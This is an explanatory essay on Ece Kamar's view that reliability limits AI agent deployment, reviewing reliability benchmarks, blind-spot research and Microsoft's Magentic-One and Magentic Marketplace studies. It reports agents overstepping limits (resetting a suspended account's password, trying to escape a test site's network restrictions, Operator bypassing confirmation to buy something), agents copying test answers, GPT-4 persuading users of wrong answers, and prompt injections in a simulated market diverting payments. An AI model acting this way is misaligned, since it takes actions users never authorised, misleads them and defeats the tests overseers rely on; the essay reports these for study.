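# Ece Kamar on reliability as the limit on deploying AI agents

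## What Kamar argues and where she has said it

Ece Kamar is a computer scientist who studies how people and AI systems work together. She led Microsoft's AI Frontiers research lab until 2026 and is now chief technology officer of Turing, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to AI developers and helps large firms use AI. In talks and interviews since 2023, she has argued that stronger models are not enough to make AI agents usable. She says agents must also behave dependably, and people must be able to watch, correct and stop them.

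An AI agent acts on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot only answers. If a user asks for a flight, a chatbot can list some, but an agent can go to the airline's site, choose a seat and pay. In Microsoft's *Decoding Agents*, an interview for business readers that probably dates from 2025, Kamar described a loop in which the agent perceives its surroundings, decides on an action, perceives what the action has changed, and decides again until it has finished the task.

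Kamar also uses the terms capability and reliability throughout her argument. Capability is what an agent can achieve, and researchers usually measure it as the share of test tasks the agent completes. Reliability is how dependably the agent behaves as intended when someone repeats the task or changes the conditions, including how predictably it fails. Suppose an agent completes 80 out of 100 tasks on every run. Its users can learn to do the other 20 themselves if those are the same each time, but not if they change from run to run. The 2026 paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes a similar distinction between reliability and success rates, and divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Kamar uses the words more loosely, which makes her somewhat harder to interpret.

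### From a Harvard thesis to GPT-4

Kamar was working on agents long before language models made them practical. She took her doctorate at Harvard in 2010, under Barbara Grosz, with a thesis on agents that work with people. She recalled in *Building Responsible AI for the New Era*, an episode of the podcast From Startup to Exit from the entrepreneurs' network TiE Seattle, that she ran experiments on how to build agents that people perceive as partners and designed ways for an agent to decide how best to support someone. One project, with a children's hospital at Stanford, was a set of agents to coordinate care for chronic diseases, but it never ran in a hospital. Ray, in *AI agents*, a November 2024 feature on Microsoft's news site, quotes her as saying of those years that "we lacked that general problem-solving power", so by her own account agents were limited by capability for most of her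 career.

Kamar joined Microsoft Research first as an intern, then as a fellow, then permanently. Her early work there used data that crowds produced on social media and on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Once deep learning took off, she began to study how data shape a model's behaviour, including how face-recognition errors differed by race and gender. That took her into what Microsoft calls responsible AI. According to Microsoft, she also advised Aether, the company's committee on AI ethics. In January 2018 she talked to Microsoft Research (2018) about the complementary strengths of people and machines and about the "blind spots" of AI systems, the kinds of situation in which a system errs with no sign that it is likely to. Her Microsoft Research staff profile gives her personal research aim as systems that "function reliably in the open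 world in collaboration with people".

Kamar's team had access to OpenAI's GPT-4 in the months before its release in March 2023 and looked for faults. They found hallucinations (fluent statements that are false) and studied prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions. The model also astonished her, and she joined Sébastien Bubeck and others in writing a paper on its "sparks" of artificial general intelligence. She told From Startup to Exit that three months earlier she would have thought anyone who suggested such a paper was crazy.

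At AI Frontiers her teams built AutoGen, an open-source tool that splits a task among several agents, and the Phi family of small language models. Turing (2026) announced her appointment on 1 September. Two weeks later, on 14 September, her old lab became part of Microsoft AI, as the lab's page, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, records. Kamar had already left by then. (Turing credits her with over 20 years at Microsoft. Her own figure in 2025 was 15, which fits better with a doctorate in 2010.)

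### The model and the system

Kamar laid out the basic argument in April 2023 on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, which shares its name with the lab. The host, Ashley Llorens, opened by asking how a model differs from a system. Llorens defined a model as a program that a computer has learned from data and that maps inputs to outputs. The system is what a company deploys, and the model is one part of it.

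Kamar answered that models have no purpose and are trained to replicate what is in their data. People build systems for a reason, and the reason she cares about is value to users. Even a remarkable model falls short of that, because helping someone takes some knowledge of their goals and habits and some ability to learn from that person. Her example was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code for a programmer to accept or reject. Copilot had no information about whether she wanted code that colleagues could still follow after she left a project. It also didn't learn from feedback the way a colleague does when told "next time, don't do that".

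Kamar also said that the system that really matters is the "hybrid human-AI system", and she called for measuring how well people and AI work together. Developers had relied on numbers such as model size and benchmark results, but she wanted criteria that start from the user. One was consistency, meaning that people should not have to relearn how to give instructions each time a new model arrives.

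Much of the episode covers fixes her group was building around GPT-4. One was grounding, which means giving the model relevant material along with the question. Search answers became more accurate when the model received the top search results as context. Another was to instruct the model to cite a source for each fact, partly to tie its answers to real documents and partly so that users could follow the links and check. For testing, the team had GPT-4 simulate conversations and flag possible hallucinations in them, to produce test data at scale. People then had to review the results, since the model also made mistakes as a judge. Kamar said that "human eyes are always going to be important as the final checkers," and for the gravest risks, such as wrong answers to critical health questions, she wanted people to probe the system directly.

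Early testing also found a fault that Kamar called manipulation. GPT-4 was poor at identifying gaps in its knowledge, and it might even try to persuade a user that a wrong answer was right. Relying on the model's own confidence therefore doesn't protect users from being misled.

The distinction between model and system is useful, but it is a definition and doesn't by itself show where the hard problems are. A missing piece might equally come from engineering around the model or from the next model. Kamar seems to have been aware of this, since she called grounding and prompting short-term measures and looked forward to models that would hallucinate less in the first place.

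### Obstacles and remedies, 2024

Kamar gave a keynote, *Phase Transition in AI*, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2024. She promised to move from amazement at GPT-4 to the limits of current models, and to research that would make future systems more efficient, sustainable, controllable and valuable. Her October 2024 interview with Eye on A.I. was mostly about agents. About a quarter of the hour covered the difficulty of setting boundaries for them, the risks when they interact with each other, ways of making them trustworthy, and lessons from human factors, the study of how people cope with automated machinery.

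Her clearest list of blockers dates from that December, in Tech Brew's *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents*. Asked what had to happen before systems of many agents became widespread, Kamar replied, "One of the blockers is performance and capabilities and reliability," treating the three as a single item. In support, she said that the best agents did 30 to 35% of test tasks "in reliable ways", compared with about 85% for people. She called the difference a capability gap and said that the field had to bridge it to make agents more reliable. By the stricter definitions, the capability gap and the reliability gap are different, and a success rate mainly measures capability. Her lab has since separated the two, and its page lists closing the "capability gap" and closing the "reliability gap" as distinct lines of research.

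Safety was the other obstacle. When an agent buys a ticket, the user has to be able to count on it to buy the right one. Kamar expected the problem to get harder once agents from different owners began to deal with each other, because each agent would have to establish that the other was authentic and decide what information to share.

Her remedies were mostly things to build around the model:

- Human oversight came first. Unless a system performs almost perfectly, she said, people have to be in charge of it, understand how it works and be able to correct it, and agents must not be able to override them. Her lab was building an interface for this, where users could see what agents were doing and accept or change it.
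- Agents also needed memory and the ability to learn from feedback. If a user has corrected an agent once, it should do the task the corrected way next time. Kamar tied this to trust, which people develop by seeing a system behave repeatedly as they expect.

Kamar complained that people were so focused on the models that they neglected how all these parts would fit together. But she also said that any advance in the models "pushes the whole stack up". She expected no slowdown in the field, though she had no data on whether scale alone was bringing diminishing returns.

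Kamar acknowledged in the interview that models had taken over part of the surrounding system's work within about a year. AutoGen had become popular because a single model could not plan a complex job, so developers had one agent divide the work among others. By December 2024, she said, models such as OpenAI's o1 could do some of that reasoning by themselves. She thought orchestration would still be needed because organisations were creating lasting agents with different kinds of expertise and would have to coordinate them. She may be right, but anyone who, like Kamar, emphasises the missing pieces outside the model has to account for how quickly models can absorb them.

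### "Even more critical", 2025

Kamar made her strongest statement on From Startup to Exit, about a week after Microsoft's Build conference in May 2025. When a host asked how she balanced ethics and safety against what the technology could achieve, she answered that each jump in capability brings a jump in risk. She described the stages she had seen, from biased face recognition to hallucinating language models and then to agents that act.

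Kamar argued that agents' capability itself creates the difficulty. When its first approach fails, an agent that reasons well tries another, and it may have email, a browser and other tools to use. It can therefore take actions that its designers never thought to forbid. For example, an agent stopped by a newspaper's login window might try to reset the user's password. Until people really understand these systems, she said, she could not imagine them working without human accountability and oversight. She said the layer of interaction, control and safety would be "even more critical than the fundamental technology layer" for making agents work in the real world.

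The "fundamental technology layer" seems to mean the foundation models the hosts had brought up earlier. Kamar's claim is about deployment, and she was not saying that research on those models matters less in general. She was also speaking off the cuff at the end of a long answer. Still, the claim goes further than her Tech Brew interview, where she mentioned both control and capability without ranking them.

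Kamar's long-standing prediction that models would become commodities, which she discussed in the same conversation, helps explain the ranking. She pointed to the 1,800 models that developers could choose from in Microsoft's catalogue. If many suppliers can provide a good enough model, something other than the model has to set one agent apart from another. (The prediction has held up better for routine work than at the frontier, where a few companies still lead.) She made a similar point about tools. An agent that books travel through a structured programming interface can easily do it reliably, while an agent that reads the screen and clicks like a person can go anywhere but is harder to make reliable. The way engineers connect a model to the world therefore affects the agent's reliability, however strong the model is.

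Her other statements that year were milder. In the Microsoft interview she asked for "informed trust", which means knowing enough about an agent's work to step in when necessary. In July she co-wrote *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that keeps people involved while agents work. When her lab tested a simulated marketplace with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, TechRadar's *Microsoft built a fake marketplace* reported her view that such research is vital for understanding how agents collaborate. In *Navigating the AI Horizon*, the announcement of a lecture at Berkeley on 10 December, Kamar (2025) said the main job "isn't simply building smarter machines", because people also have to become wise enough to steer them.

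When Kamar joined Turing in September 2026, she attributed the difficulty to customers, saying that many enterprises want to harness AI "but often don't know how". She did not mention reliability in her remarks in the press release, but a few sentences are thin evidence that she has changed her mind.

### How far "bottleneck" fits

Some of Kamar's views have hardly changed since her thesis. She judges an AI system by what it does for the person using it, and she wants that person to stay in control. In both 2023 and 2024, she called for agents that learn from their users.

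Her view of autonomy has shifted more. In 2023 she said that her group was building agents "not to act independently in the world", and that none of its systems was meant to automate a person's role. In 2025 she included autonomy in her definition of an agent. She described a Microsoft project in which agents help cancer specialists prepare for meetings on difficult cases, and insisted that the doctors stay involved because lives depend on it. But she could imagine agents taking over the easier cases where less is at stake, with people approving the results. How much people hand over would depend on how much confidence the agents had earned. Reliability is therefore more important to her argument than it was in 2023, because people's willingness to delegate work now depends on it.

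Kamar's employers have had a commercial interest in this argument. Microsoft sells agents and the tools for building and supervising them, and Ray's article, which quotes her, mostly describes those products. Turing earns money by helping companies deploy agents. Both businesses benefit from the message that models need a good deal of work around them before they are useful. But telling a business newsletter that the best agents complete about a third of their tasks does little to promote agents, and she held the core of her view when there were almost no such products to sell.

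Kamar's own word was "blockers", not "bottleneck", and she grouped reliability with performance and capability in the first of them. A bottleneck, strictly speaking, is the one constraint that limits progress, so easing any other makes no difference. Kamar does not see reliability that way, since she says that better models improve everything built on them. The word better fits her account of the field's past, when for years agents lacked general problem-solving power and good design for human partnership could not make up for it. In that account, language models supplied the power, and people building agents then ran into the obstacles she had been studying all along.

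## Whether agents' reliability keeps pace with their capability

Kamar told Tech Brew in December 2024 that the best agents completed 30 to 35% of test tasks, while people completed about 85%. She was drawing on tests that her own lab ran. *Magentic-One* (2024), which the lab had published a month earlier, describes a system in which one agent plans a job and directs four others that operate tools such as web browsers and computer terminals. The lab tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and on AssistantBench and WebArena, which test work on websites. The system was "statistically competitive" with the leading systems on all three, so Kamar's figures were probably representative of the field. She expected advances in models' memory and learning to start closing the gap between agents and people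 within a year.

Agents have since come close to her figure for humans, though on a different mix of tests. The highest success rate on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which uses GAIA and a customer service test, is 80%, and its newest models date from mid-2026. Agents have improved even faster on harder work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

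Two years of progress have addressed much of Kamar's complaint about agents' low success rates. But she was also concerned about reliability, which a success rate doesn't measure.

### What a success rate leaves out

If an agent succeeds at a task in 90% of its runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding in all of eight runs is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost 100%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the chance of success in all k runs pass^k. A programmer who can discard failed attempts may care mostly about pass@k, but a company whose agent issues the same kind of refund all day needs pass^k.

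The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a job. In *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that if a model has a 1% error rate and plans over 5,000 steps, the errors compound until the chance of a right answer is "random". Taken literally, his figures imply much worse odds, because 0.99 to the power 5,000 is less than one in a billion trillion. Agents now finish long jobs, so either they err far less often per step or they notice and repair many of their mistakes. Magentic-One's lead agent, for example, keeps a record of progress so that it can recover from errors.

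Independence is a poor assumption for repeated runs of the same task too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its test tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks of a length where it succeeded about half the time. If every run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on under 2% of these tasks. It did so on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

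An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs could succeed in all eight of its runs on as few as 43% of tasks or as many as 90%. The figure is 43% if every run of every task has the same 90% chance of success, and 90% if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others. Real agents fall somewhere between, and finding out where requires running each task repeatedly.

### The Princeton measurements

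In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, six researchers at Princeton University devised twelve metrics for four dimensions of reliability. They took the dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when someone repeats the task? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of time, money and other resources |
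| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Faults in its tools; changes to data formats and tool interfaces; rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | Compliance; severity of harm |

The researchers designed the outcome metric to measure reliability separately from success. For each task, they take the share of successful runs, p, and compute (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that both complete 80% of their tasks can therefore score differently. An agent that completes the same 80 out of 100 tasks on every run scores 1, while one with an 80% chance of completing each task scores 0.36.

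The predictability metrics are calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. The Brier score reflects both, and is based on the squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

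The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent talks to simulated customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. For the final version, they also corrected a mistake in the outcome formula and closed some loopholes in the GAIA tests, after finding many cases of agents going straight to online copies of the test for the answers.

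Over those 24 months, success rates climbed but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which is more structured, and barely on GAIA. The latest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

Most agents coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when a request was merely reworded. Kamar had raised a closely related problem in 2023, asking for systems that don't make people relearn how to give instructions. Calibration improved noticeably and agents broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency barely changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

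On the leaderboard of Princeton's tracker, the three most accurate agents, all at about 80%, score between 0.77 and 0.84 for consistency, while the three least accurate, at 17 to 28%, score between 0.72 and 0.76. Predictability accounts for most of the difference in overall reliability, at about 0.8 for the top three and between 0.43 and 0.59 for the bottom three. But the overall score uses only the Brier metric for predictability, and an agent that always claimed complete confidence would get a Brier score equal to its success rate. The most accurate agent succeeds 80% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.81. Its discrimination score is 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which of its answers are wrong. Some of the measured improvement in reliability therefore seems to be just improvement in accuracy.

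The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it nearly always fails. A high reliability score therefore means little unless the agent also has a decent success rate.

This is the best evidence for treating reliability as a separate problem, as Kamar's old lab does on its Microsoft Research page. Still, the study covers two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and uses a single software setup for each. It also doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for the newest models.

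### Whether better models bring reliability with them

One might object that reliability will improve as models become more capable, without separate work on it. This year's model may reliably complete a task that last year's completed half the time, and if models keep improving, the tasks they do unreliably will be ones that nobody would have given an agent before.

METR's work offers a good deal of support for this. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent has a given chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 50% success, the horizon of the best public models was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

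The exact time horizons are uncertain, but their growth seems robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

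A model's time horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio held for a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50%, its horizon at 80% would be about five hours, still far longer than GPT-5's at either level. METR says that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar and expects the same at higher success rates, as the objection predicts.

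METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, however. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending METR's fitted curve for GPT-5 to 99% gives a horizon of roughly half a minute. That estimate is too uncertain to rely on, since the curve may well have the wrong shape so far out, but it gives some idea of how much shorter tasks may need to be for an agent to succeed almost always rather than usually.

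*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton about their first draft, lists among the ways they could be wrong the objection that if an agent is right 99% of the time, perhaps people can tolerate failures they can't foresee. Their own formula partly supports this, since high enough accuracy brings consistency with it. An agent with a 99% success rate can't score below 0.96 for outcome consistency, however its failures are distributed, whereas one at 80% can score as low as 0.36.

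They say autonomous work with high stakes needs between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. They concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight line through their early results would have reached perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to stay linear, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That is a reasonable guess from engineering experience, but the disagreement about whether better models are enough depends heavily on it.

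Evidence from ordinary work supports the optimists less. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. So on real work, agents succeeded about half the time on tasks much shorter than METR's 27 hours. Their success rate was rising quickly, though, from 23% in March.

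Agents' results vary widely between kinds of work, which OpenAI's average doesn't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, the part of the system that runs a finished model for users. Researchers who know this can have agents do the monitoring and write the inference code themselves.

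In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks are misleading. By Naam's ratios, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on internal work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam compares these with a horizon of 26.7 hours, converted from scores on another index into METR's units, so the size of the contrast depends on that conversion. Some of the tasks employees give agents may also be impossible, an objection Naam's post considers. If more than a fifth of them are, no agent can reach 80%, however reliable it is.

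Simpler tests support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are still improving at this task, though. METR rates newer ones "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" a year earlier.

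Most of these results are about capability, though. An agent that can't design a useful evaluation lacks the skill, so running it eight times wouldn't produce occasional successes. METR's June test of Claude Mythos 5 is more relevant to Kamar's concern about reliability. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and METR (2026) thought it likely couldn't "fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks.

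Better models are more reliable, at least in the sense that any given task becomes safer to hand over to them. But the Princeton results suggest that the gain in reliability is smaller than their success rates imply, and that agents have made especially little progress in behaving consistently when they repeat a task.

### Release and unsupervised use

Events in 2026 pose a more practical challenge to Kamar's view that reliability limits the deployment of agents. In September, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's accounts. On 2 December, the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA.

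Companies released agents before the agents were almost perfect. In 2024 Kamar said that work on safety, trust and control would have to come together for agents "to become a reality in the world, rather than a research subject". If she meant that agents would remain a research subject until then, these releases are evidence against her claim.

The usual reply is that releasing an agent is different from trusting it to work alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* distinguishes agents that assist a person from agents whose output is final. Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews what they write. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. A shopping agent can be of either kind, depending on whether it asks the user before it pays. That safeguard can fail.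 In 2025, Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase.

The reply is sound, and Kamar's remarks about human oversight suggest she would accept it. Unreliability was also the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, which the Princeton researchers cite. But if every successful product counted as supervised, no evidence could count against her view. The number of accounts doesn't settle the matter, because people can set up an agent and then give it only trivial errands or check everything it does. Better evidence would be how often users let an agent spend money or write to other people without reviewing the action first. If that became common while agents' consistency stayed at the level the Princeton researchers found, Kamar would have overestimated how much reliability people require before they delegate.

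## Finding errors that an agent does not recognise

In the Princeton tests, even the most accurate agent's confidence poorly predicted its errors. Kamar was studying this problem years before anyone built agents from language models. In her January 2018 interview with Microsoft Research, she traced it to data collection, which she said "is not a real science". Developers rely on their own assumptions about what to collect, and a model can't learn what they leave out. She also complained that researchers worked hard to raise accuracy from 98% to 98.5% on existing datasets but spent very little time watching what their systems did with real people.

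### White dogs and missing ambulances

Suppose a developer trains a model to tell cats from dogs, and all the dogs in the training photos are black while the cats are white or brown. Colour is enough to separate the two, so the model may ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call this kind of confident error an unknown unknown. An error the model is unsure about is a known unknown. A common way to find errors is to ask people to check the cases where a model is least sure, but this finds only the known unknowns.

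Their alternative needs no access to the model's workings or its training data. It starts with all the cases that the model has confidently put in one category, say "cat", and looks for the ones that don't belong there. A person supplies the true label, but only for a limited number of cases, so the method has to choose them well. It has two steps:

1. One algorithm sorts the cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, and gives each group a short description. The model probably judges similar cases by similar logic, so if one white dog is an error, the others in its group are likely to be errors too.
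2. Another algorithm decides which group to take the next case from, treating the groups like slot machines with unknown odds. It tries each group once. After that it picks the group with the highest total of two numbers, the average payoff so far and a bonus for groups it knows little about. The payoff from a label is 1 if it reveals an error and 0 if it doesn't, minus a charge for the labeller's time.

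The researchers tested this search on three collections of text and one of 25,000 cat and dog photos, with enough labels to check 20% of the suspect cases. On the photos, it repeatedly checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely checked white cats. It did better than checking at random, checking the least confident cases, or checking the photos least like the training data, even though that last method had access to the training data.

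The method relies on errors forming clusters that the available features can describe. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without such clusters, no algorithm would do better than blind search. In three of their four tests, they created the errors by removing whole subgroups from the training data, which more or less guaranteed clusters. The fourth test was fairer because they trained the model on electronics reviews and tested it on book reviews.

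Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator. If a driving simulator has no emergency vehicles, an agent trained in it will confidently drive past a real ambulance when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator won't help, because the agent can't tell a road with an ambulance from a road without one. The researchers define a blind spot as a simulated situation where the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that the agent can't distinguish from it.

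A teacher who can see what the agent can't may help by demonstrating the task while the agent notes where it would have acted differently, or by watching the agent and correcting it. Both kinds of feedback are noisy. An agent may act acceptably on a hundred similar-looking roads and then meet an ambulance on the next, so no number of "safe" labels can prove that a situation is safe. Demonstrations also produce false alarms, because the agent's action may differ from the teacher's and be just as good.

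The researchers combined the labels using a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating which situations are blind spots and estimating how often the labels are wrong, until both sets of estimates stabilise. They then trained a classifier to predict blind spots in situations the teacher had never commented on. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. For example, an agent with no concept of an ambulance may still detect a large vehicle of an unusual colour. When the classifier predicts a blind spot, the agent asks for help.

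They tried this in two simple video games, with a program as the teacher. In one, based on Flappy Bird, the agent had to steer a bird between pipes. It couldn't tell steel pipes from copper ones, and flying high near some of the copper ones was dangerous. These are the results with a lenient teacher, who objected only to the worse mistakes:

| What the agent learned from | Score | How often it asked for help |
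|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it never asked) | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with a review of each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations alone | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Nothing (it always asked) | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking only 14% of the time. Reviewed demonstrations made it do worse than no help. A skilled player flies low near the dangerous pipes, so a demonstration does not show what happens to an agent that flies high. The review also removed the false alarms, which had been making the agent cautious. Watching what the agent did wrong was therefore more useful here than showing it what to do right, though the corrected agent still did badly.

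### Goals that leave things out

An agent can also do harm while completing its task exactly as instructed. A self-driving car that minimises travel time will drive fast through puddles and soak pedestrians. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses the term "negative side effects" for undesired effects like these, which an agent's actions have in addition to the intended ones.

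They give three reasons why an agent may not know about these effects beforehand. Designers find it hard to think of them all, people use the agent in different places from those where developers tested it, and users' preferences vary and are hard to encode. A sensible goal therefore does not guarantee that an agent will avoid these effects. Self-driving cars in Boston were instructed not to run into obstacles, so they stopped for seagulls that would not move. Engineers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds.

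Saisubramanian and colleagues also distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as bad. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that people mind scratches. Many side effects don't stop the agent from finishing its task, so runs with these side effects still count towards its success rate.

People can tell an agent which side effects bother them, but their feedback is expensive and may be late or biased. In related work, the same three researchers had an agent learn a penalty for side effects from feedback. The agent then avoided those effects as far as it could without letting its performance on the main task fall below a set limit. The researchers say this method is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects because the agent still prioritises the main task.

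### What Magentic-One's agents did

Kamar's 2025 examples on From Startup to Exit describe side effects of this kind, although she didn't use the term. Her newspaper login example came from asking Magentic-One's agents to complete a New York Times crossword. She also described agents that worked out they could hire a person on Mechanical Turk, and others that were "ready to file" a request to the government for a document that had disappeared from the internet.

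The stories are easy to retell as things that agents did. *Magentic-One* has a section on risks that overlaps with her account, though it mentions neither the crossword nor Mechanical Turk. Together, the two sources support the following:

| Action | How far it went | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to log in until the site suspended the account | Done, on a test website | Magentic-One |
| Accepting cookie notices and terms of use without asking anyone | Done | Magentic-One |
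| Resetting the suspended account's password | Attempted | Magentic-One |
| Leaving an imitation of Reddit to work on the real one | Attempted, but network restrictions blocked it | Magentic-One |
| Asking people for help on social media or by email | Attempted in a handful of cases, without success | Magentic-One |
| Requesting a document from the government | Drafted | Both |
| Hiring someone on Mechanical Turk | Identified as an option | Kamar |
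| Resetting a user's newspaper password to reach a crossword | Imagined by Kamar | Kamar |

Kamar's best-known example, the crossword password reset, never happened. She introduced it with "you could easily imagine", and it would have required access to the user's email. But her fear was reasonable, because her lab had seen something very similar. A configuration error kept the agents out of a test website, and after their failed logins got the account suspended, they tried to reset its password.

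The attempts to recruit people failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, such as a working email account, or because human observers stopped them.

### First offers and fake awards

When agents deal with each other, they can make errors that are hard to detect by looking at any one agent. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Magentic Marketplace*, using the simulated market that Kamar's lab built. (She isn't an author, but they thank her for feedback.) Customers' agents search for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. Each customer wants up to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music, and a purchase that lacks any of them is worth nothing.

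The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some small open-weight models. When given the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. Longer lists of search results led the agents to make worse choices. As the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

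In the test of competing proposals, every model that managed to buy anything strongly favoured the first proposal it received. The models accepted it 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, and point out that businesses in such a market would gain more from faster replies than from better food. These rates don't show how much customers lost, since a customer loses nothing when the model takes the first of several equally good offers. A developer who compared these models only with each other would have seen nothing odd, because they nearly all behaved the same way.

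They differed much more when businesses tried to manipulate them. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, some spread rumours of food poisoning at competitors, and some hid instructions to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of it. GPT-4.1 mostly resisted, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash, except when the hidden instructions posed as an emergency. With GPT-4o and two of the small models, hidden instructions could divert every payment to the manipulator. (Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post on the study, credits Sonnet 4 with the perfect record, but its chart is for Sonnet 4.5.)

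Sonnet 4.5 resisted every trick but still took the first offer almost every time, so robustness against one kind of error is weak evidence of robustness against another. The models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may well not have some of these faults. The market is also a simulator, with invented businesses and agents that never learn from earlier purchases. Like the driving simulator without ambulances, it can only reveal errors that occur in the situations its designers included.

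Kamar co-wrote a 2026 post on red-teaming a network of agents, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses. Microsoft Research warns that agents are always on and communicate faster than people, so information one agent shares can cross a network in minutes. An early social network for agents attracted tens of thousands of them within days and soon filled with spam and scams.

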